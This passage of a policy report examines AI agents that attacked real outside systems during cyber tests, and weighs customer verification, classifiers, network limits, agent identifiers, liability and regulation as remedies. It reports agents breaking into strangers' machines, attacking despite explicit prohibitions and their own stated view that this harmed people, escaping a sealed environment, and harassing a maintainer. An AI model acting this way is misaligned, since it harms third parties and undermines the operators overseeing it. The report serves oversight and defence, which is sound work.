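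When questioned directly after about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the permitted scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions.

The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly prohibiting attacks. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 samples. This suggests that a clear prohibition is far more effective at preventing attacks than a list of facts, and gives the owner a good deal of control. But three in 25 is a high failure rate for an order not to attack, and with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 30%. Owners usually put such limits in an agent's main instructions, where they may work better than in a summary.

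Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. For some of the six, the gap between answers and actions was much less clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

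Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit written reasoning about real-world harm. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Anthropic suggests that an agent's notes and earlier actions create "momentum" by making it seem that somebody has already approved its course of action.

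Anthropic's experiments on its own incidents gave mixed results. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. The internal research model, which had stopped by itself in the real incident, kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

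An owner therefore has partial control over an agent, and the degree of control depends on the model. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But newer models aren't reliably better. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

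### How much the test conditions explain

These agents were in hacking tests with the safeguards off, and they had orders to break into something. Most customers' agents have no such orders, so the results may not apply to them. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked its three main incidents. AISI warned that it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions, and there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

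The instructions were also poor. Some of AISI's prompts contained an error that led the agent to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within its limits. AISI hadn't told the agents that they mustn't deceive people or that they could use the internet only to download tools. Anthropic had told Claude something false about its environment and hadn't specified which systems were in scope. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the set-up was more to blame than the model.

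This objection is right about ordinary use. These cases don't show that an agent booking meetings is likely to attack a stranger. Even among hacking tests, the rate varied widely with the set-up. Agents overstepped in about one in 12 of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's July search found break-ins in about one in 23,500. A testing firm that started 20 agents every night would have one or two bad runs a night at the first rate and about one every three years at the second. Many of the runs Anthropic searched may have had no working internet connection, so the lower figure probably understates the risk for a firm whose agents are online.

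It is much less persuasive about trusted customers. Providers lift safeguards for them, and many of them want agents to attack things. Anthropic says Mythos 5 "likewise runs without cyber safeguards" for the partners with access to it, and in August the company was still developing rules for those partners. A vetted security team using Mythos 5 is therefore in a fairly similar position to AISI.

It is also normal for customers to give agents bad instructions. They can mistype an address, forget to say what is off limits or misunderstand what a supplier has switched on, as two specialist companies did here. AISI says bad prompts don't fully explain what happened, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

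Anthropic changed its view in September after a closer look. It wrote that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real, and that its models had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also regretted making strong claims in July about what Claude believed, based only on what Claude had written.

At least one related case has occurred outside testing. Anthropic describes an autonomous agent, built with the open-source software OpenClaw, that submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. This was harassment rather than a break-in, and we can't tell from one case how often agents do this, but nobody had set the agent a hacking challenge.

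### What it helped to know

Once somebody had noticed the problem, it was very useful that the operators were known and willing to be found. AISI contacted GitHub before publishing, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had approached. AISI and Anthropic shared findings, and a few researchers from each read the unredacted records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day in October as AISI's analysis. AISI and Anthropic also agreed to give METR access for independent reviews.

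By contrast, if an agent attacked from a borrowed account, the person named on the account couldn't explain what the agent had been told to do, clean up after it or hand over its records. The person who could would have good reason to stay silent. The Hugging Face case also became much easier to resolve once investigators knew that OpenAI was responsible. A provider that doesn't know its customers can't offer victims these benefits.

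However, monitoring revealed the attacks in AISI's case, and a search of old records revealed them in Anthropic's; knowing the operators' names did not. The two victims that Anthropic reached didn't know about the break-ins, or who was responsible, until Anthropic chose to look and then to tell them. A less scrupulous company whose identity was just as well known could have neither looked nor told them.

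Knowing the customer also didn't prevent any of the attacks. Trust probably made them more likely, because providers turn off the filters only for customers they trust. The measures that might have stopped the agents, such as blocking internet access or watching the runs live, would have worked just as well for an anonymous customer.

### Liability for what nobody intended

If an operator is identified, victims can sue them and governments can prosecute them. That may make operators more careful, even if it has no effect on the agent.

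Criminal law is poorly suited to these cases because the main US computer crime statute applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". A researcher who set up a test in good faith did not intend the agent to access a stranger's computer. A prosecutor would have difficulty making a case against even a careless operator.

Civil law offers more. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so rules that depend on intention could let their users escape responsibility. They propose objective standards instead, such as a duty of reasonable care, and argue that the people who design, deploy and use these programs should be held responsible for them.

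California's case against OpenAI may test that idea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026), the state sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That allegation could succeed even if OpenAI did not intend the attack, and it doesn't depend on identity checks, because everyone already knew who ran the agents.

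Operators will probably find it harder from now on to argue that they could not have foreseen an agent overstepping. AISI explained that it had not previously been clear that agents with safety training needed explicit instructions not to misuse the internet or deceive people. That explanation was reasonable in July 2026, but a company that leaves the same limits unstated next year will have to explain why it ignored several published warnings.

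Under a negligence rule, an operator pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that both rules can lead people to take proper precautions, but that negligence gives them too little reason to limit how much of a risky activity they do. Careful instructions don't remove the risk from agents, so under a negligence rule, a firm that had taken every reasonable precaution could run 1,000 agents instead of ten and leave strangers to bear the additional harm.

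Either rule works only if the victim finds out. Suppose a series of tests has a 10% chance of causing £500,000 of damage to an outsider, and live monitoring that costs £20,000 would cut the chance to 1%. If the operator always had to pay for the damage, monitoring would save it £45,000 on average, more than twice its cost. If victims noticed the damage and traced it to the operator only one time in three, the average saving would fall to £15,000, and an operator that cared only about money wouldn't buy the monitoring. These figures are invented, but the two of Anthropic's victims that could be reached had noticed nothing.

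Liability can even discourage an operator from looking for incidents. By searching its old records, Anthropic gave three organisations information that they could use to sue it. A company less concerned about its reputation might prefer not to search, much as OpenAI's duty to report misuse may discourage customers from monitoring for it. A legal duty to tell victims would help only with incidents that the operator knows about. The Record reported that the summer's disclosures had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards.

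It also isn't obvious who should pay. Irregular built the environments in which Claude attacked real companies, Anthropic wrote the prompts, and neither checked the internet connection properly. Anthropic suspects that flaws in Claude's training also contributed, because some training tasks had rewarded cheating. A customer can't fix a model's training, but it can state the limits of a job and keep somebody on call. The responsibility and repayment clauses in OpenAI's trusted-access terms give the customer a strong reason to be careful. They also give OpenAI somewhat less reason to worry about what its models do for a careful customer, unless that customer can't afford to pay.

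The incidents made the operators more careful, although liability may have had little to do with it. AISI promised tighter network controls and live monitoring within a week of discovering the attack. By the end of August, Anthropic required every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to state what was in scope, isolate the test from the internet by default and monitor it in real time. All of this happened before California sued anyone. Fear of lawsuits may have played a part, but so may embarrassment and a wish not to harm third parties. Anthropic's new rules don't apply to customers using models with the standard safeguards, who still decide how closely to watch their agents.

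## Controls that act on the agent instead of its owner

After July, AISI and Anthropic adopted network limits and live monitoring, which restrict an agent whether or not its owner fears the consequences. These controls suggest a middle position in the argument, that knowing the customer restrains an agent only when someone ties limits on use to the customer's identity. Verifying that identity is then mainly a reason to set different limits for different customers.

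The earlier example of the retailer's red team is a good test of this position. The retailer passed every check, but its agent still used a password it had found to log in to a payroll supplier's machine outside the 256 approved addresses.

### What Daybreak restricts after approval

Approval for Daybreak doesn't change anything by itself. To run an agent on GPT-6 Cyber through the API, the retailer has to satisfy several more conditions, which OpenAI sets out for organisations:

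1. OpenAI approves the company for the Red tier, and separately for this model.
2. The company makes its staff use single sign-on, so that one company login controls their access.
3. An owner of the company's API account switches Red on for a particular project, which is a section of the account with its own keys. The default project isn't eligible, and someone who owns only the project can't make the change.
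4. The agent's software uses a key from that project and, by default, connects from a network address on an approved list.
5. Each request names the model and includes a setting that asks for Red.

If the project uses zero data retention, OpenAI generally also requires Private Safety Processing, its automated monitoring system.

Under these conditions, the relaxed safeguards don't apply to most of the retailer's software. For example, if the retailer runs a customer-service chatbot in another project, someone who hijacks the chatbot still faces the ordinary safeguards.

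With earlier models, a request that left out the per-request setting got the highest tier available. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies standard safeguards to such a request, so forgetting the setting no longer relaxes them. The setting controls which program gets the relaxed safeguards, but the retailer's engineers will probably write it into the agent's software once. Every request the agent sends overnight will then include it, without anyone reconsidering it before each action.

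The address list covers only the connections that the agent's software makes to OpenAI to get the model's next reply. It does not limit which other machines the software can connect to and test from the retailer's own server. The request to OpenAI that led to the payroll login would have come from an approved address.

OpenAI warns approved customers that it may still stop a request, slow it down or send it to a different model, and that the model may decline to help. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often the company's models complete requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Red, completed 95.0%.

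Blue removes OpenAI's automatic screening of cybersecurity requests, so the small difference between the first two figures suggests that most refusals come from the model's own training. A Blue customer has passed an identity check but still gets almost no help with this kind of work, while a Red customer gets help with nearly all of it. The test measures whether the model answered, not whether a Red customer's agent would attack the right machine.

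Anthropic uses similar switches and enforces some of its conditions in software. In its developer console, a workspace (its equivalent of a project) can't use Red Team Access until the customer turns off API keys. The same rule will apply to Defense Access from 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends short-lived credentials instead of API keys. If a customer exceeds its tier's user limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

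### Classifiers that judge the request

Real-time classifiers, automatic filters that can block a request as it arrives, can work in stages. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the filters OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 include a fast classifier that checks every conversation for content about cybersecurity or biology. If it finds any, a reasoning model checks whether the response would break OpenAI's rules, and blocks it if so. Another classifier monitors the model's internal activity while it writes, and can pause the answer until a separate check determines whether to continue.

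A filter can stop an agent partway through an attack without anyone knowing who the customer is, and it works just as well when the key is stolen or the account is borrowed. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, an anonymous customer's agents were under tighter restrictions in July than OpenAI's own test agents were.

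The filter's main weakness is that it has to rely on the text. The payroll login looked much like an authorised one, so a filter strict enough to stop it would often stop ordinary testing too. OpenAI acknowledges that its screening can block legitimate defensive work, and Anthropic tells approved customers to expect some blocks on work that their tier allows.

Knowing the customer helps a provider decide which requests to block. Suppose a filter stops 1,000 requests to build an exploit from unverified customers, 200 of which come from attackers, and 1,000 from approved testing firms, five of which come from attackers. If the real numbers are anything like these invented ones, a provider could reasonably keep blocking the first group and let the second group through under closer monitoring.

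The five attackers would then get their exploits, and the filter would no longer stop an honest firm's agent that strayed. This complicates the middle position, because providers have mostly used identity as a reason to remove controls. A verified customer's agent is more restrained than an anonymous customer's only if the controls added on approval outweigh those removed.

Training can also restrict an agent without anyone knowing who the customer is. OpenAI announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November that it had trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Such training addresses the retailer's problem more directly than a filter does, provided the retailer states the scope. But in AISI's experiments, Anthropic's Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit prohibition, which is a good reason not to rely on training alone.

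### Limits on the customer's own machines

The retailer could have prevented the payroll login by setting its network to block connections from the agent's machine to any address outside the approved 256. The agent could still have found the password and tried to use it, but the connection would have failed. Unlike a written instruction, this limit doesn't depend on how the agent reasons, but it must be enforced somewhere the agent can't change it, such as on separate network equipment.

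OpenAI gave Daybreak customers similar advice in August. It told them to run security agents in isolated environments without access to the open internet or sensitive systems, to test the boundaries regularly, and to specify which systems and actions they had authorised. It also strongly encouraged, but did not require, users of Codex, its coding agent, to switch from full access to "auto-review", which evaluates actions that need extra permissions before they run and can block risky ones.

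Stricter systems are available. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions a platform from the chipmaker NVIDIA that confines each agent to a sandbox and can quarantine one that tries to leave. The quarantine runs on separate hardware, so an agent that took over its own machine presumably couldn't turn it off.

Live monitoring needs a way to notice trouble and a way to intervene. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues call this combination an "oversight layer" and point out that a trusted automatic system could intervene if there were too many warnings for a person to handle. The system could also record when a person explicitly approved an action, which would make it easier to assess responsibility if the action harmed somebody.

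Limits that customers set on their own agents can fail. OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed environment through an unknown flaw, and a tester whose agent has to download tools must leave some route open. An owner who wants an agent to attack strangers won't set limits, so these limits help far more with accidents than with deliberate misuse.

| Control | What it restricts | Would it have stopped the payroll login? | Does it need a known customer? |
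|---|---|---|---|
| Project switch and request setting | Which software gets relaxed safeguards | No, because the red team's project had them | Yes |
| Approved address list | Where requests to the provider come from | No | It needs an account, but not a verified name |
| Real-time classifier | What the model is allowed to answer | Probably not, once the retailer had approval for attack work | No |
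| Training to stay in scope | What the model chooses to do | Possibly, if the retailer stated the scope | No |
| Network restriction | Where the agent's machine can connect | Yes | No |
| Live review of actions | Which actions go ahead | Only if the reviewer noticed that the address was out of scope | No |

The network restriction works best here and doesn't require the provider to know the customer. But the provider can't set a rule on the retailer's network or easily confirm that one exists. It can ask a known customer to promise one, as Anthropic does when it requires Red Team applicants to attest to outbound network controls. A firm with something to lose then has a reason to keep the promise. This is probably the most convincing case for the middle position, because holding the customer accountable gives it a reason to maintain a control that physically limits the agent.

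### How an agent identifier would work

None of these controls helps the payroll supplier after the login. The supplier sees that somebody used a valid password from an unfamiliar address, but may not realise that an agent was involved, let alone whose agent it was.

An agent identifier would give the supplier something to trace. Chan and colleagues describe a process called identity binding, which establishes who a person or company is and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. One way it could work for the retailer is this:

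1. An issuer checks the retailer's identity and gives its agent a unique number, along with a secret key for signing messages.
2. When the agent contacts an outside system, its software sends the number and a signature.
3. The outside system checks that the signature is genuine and that the issuer hasn't cancelled the number, and then records the number in its logs.
4. If the agent does damage, the victim takes the number and the logs to the issuer, which looks up the retailer.

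The number need not reveal the retailer's name to everyone the agent contacts. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it when necessary, much as internet providers share information about their users in criminal investigations. They leave open who should be able to request the name and on what grounds. Requiring a court order would protect the retailer from prying competitors, but it might take months. The issuer could reasonably cancel the number sooner and on weaker evidence, because a cancellation is easier to reverse than a disclosure.

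Who should issue the numbers isn't settled. A model provider already knows its account holders, but it would struggle to vouch for an agent that uses several companies' models. Blycha and colleagues want an independent legal registry. They argue that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted that permission. Without that information, the payroll supplier's lawyers might trace a number only to another piece of software, which would be little use to them.

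*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls tying every action by an AI to some human "thin" identification. The paper opens with a story that shows how hard this could become. An AI assistant offers to improve a household's slow internet connection and enlists dozens of other agents from several companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the one that approved the connection.

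Tracing an action through a chain like that would require each agent to pass on a record of who it was working for. Otsuka and colleagues describe tokens that name the original user and the acting agent separately, so that a service can check both, and the principle that permissions should only narrow as one agent delegates to another. But when they wrote in April 2026, no production-ready standard let every service along a longer chain verify the links back to a person.

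### Missing, forged and misused identifiers

A number that lets a victim trace an agent may also let other people follow it. Chan and colleagues warn that reduced anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowing, and that attackers could use leaked records to find valuable agents and the services they rely on. Otsuka and colleagues discuss a partial remedy, a cryptographic proof that shows an agent holds a valid credential without revealing which one. This would stop services from comparing their records of an agent, but it would also stop a victim from tracing anyone unless the issuer kept some way to identify the credential.

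Signatures make a number hard to forge, although a thief could steal the signing key. Lying about the agent behind the number is easier. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent publishes a card that describes its skills and its operator. Otsuka and colleagues note that operators write these cards themselves, so a dishonest operator can put anything on them.

Outside certifiers may not solve this. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it did not. Sites that most needed to look honest may have been the most eager to get certified, and a badly run certification scheme for agents could also attract untrustworthy applicants.

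Missing identifiers are a bigger problem than forged ones. A criminal has no reason to give an agent an identifier, and the payroll supplier's machine accepted anyone with a working password. Identifiers would matter much more if services refused agents that lacked them. But a service often can't tell an agent from a person or an ordinary program, and ordinary programs don't have such identifiers either. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, with faster connections or higher usage limits as an incentive. Those would attract honest owners, but a criminal could keep using the ordinary channel as long as services left it open to software.

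Many law-abiding companies aren't ready for this either. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. A victim who traced a shared key would find the company but might not learn which of its agents was responsible.

An agent can also do damage under a valid identifier. If the retailer's agent had carried one, the login would still have happened, but the supplier might have reached the retailer the next morning, and other companies could have blocked that agent in the meantime. This would be useful, because two of Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them. An identifier might not have helped Hugging Face, however. If an agent's software or network equipment adds the identifier, an agent that escapes its sealed environment may no longer carry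 it.

Arbel and colleagues argue that tying agents to their owners won't be enough, because owners can't fully control what their agents do. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AI systems, that could hold property and be sued. A court could then take away money and computing power that the agents need for their own goals. This assumes that agents would take such a loss into account when deciding what to do. In AISI's experiments, agents often attacked even though they could explain why it was harmful. But nobody was threatening their resources, so the results don't settle whether such a threat would deter them. For now, it is much easier to collect damages from the retailer.

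### What the rules require

Existing law requires few of these controls, and the three sets of rules most relevant to model providers and cloud companies differ widely in what they require.

| Rule | Identity checks on customers | Monitoring of use | Duties on a company that only runs agents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Optional | Providers of the most capable models must keep monitoring risks after release | None | Voluntary, published in July 2025 |
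| California's frontier AI law | None | No general duty, but developers must report critical incidents | None | In force since January 2026 |
| US customer-identification rule for cloud providers | Required for foreign customers | Could earn a cloud provider an exemption from the identity checks | None | Proposed in January 2024, apparently never made final |

The EU code gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the union's main law on AI. It lists safeguards they can choose from, including filters on a model's inputs and outputs, access limited to vetted users, and ways of identifying models in systems of agents. The safeguards they choose must be adequate for the risk, so a company could follow the code without verifying its customers' identities. The code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act, and the European Commission's power to fine providers of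 general-purpose models took effect in August 2026.

California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so a developer that promised in its framework to vet customers would have to do so. The law defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the payroll login would fall far below them. It would also be far less serious than most of the incidents that developers must report, which involve death, injury or harm on that scale.

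The proposed US rule is the only one of the three that would make identity checks compulsory. It covers cloud services on which customers can run software they choose, so it probably wouldn't apply to ordinary API access to a model, but it would apply to a rented server on which a foreign customer runs an agent. Checking who rents the server could help a victim more than checking who holds the AI account, because the victim usually sees the server's network address and the cloud company can look up who rented it. The US Commerce Department's proposal includes a possible exemption for cloud companies that have a programme to detect and deter abuse, which suggests that the department saw controls on conduct as an acceptable substitute for some identity checks.

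None of the three rules specifies how the retailer should restrict its agent. The EU's AI Act places duties on organisations that use "high-risk" systems, but the uses it lists as high-risk include recruitment and credit scoring and not penetration testing. Otsuka and colleagues examined five jurisdictions and found that none had established a liability framework for autonomous agents.

Singapore has gone further towards regulating how companies run agents. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the country's Cyber Security Agency issued guidance in October 2025 that calls for organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, give them short-lived credentials, and stop one agent from passing privileges to another without explicit authorisation. Those measures would make an agent easier to identify and switch off. But they would not have stopped the payroll login, because the agent used a password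 it had found in a file, not privileges passed to it by another agent.
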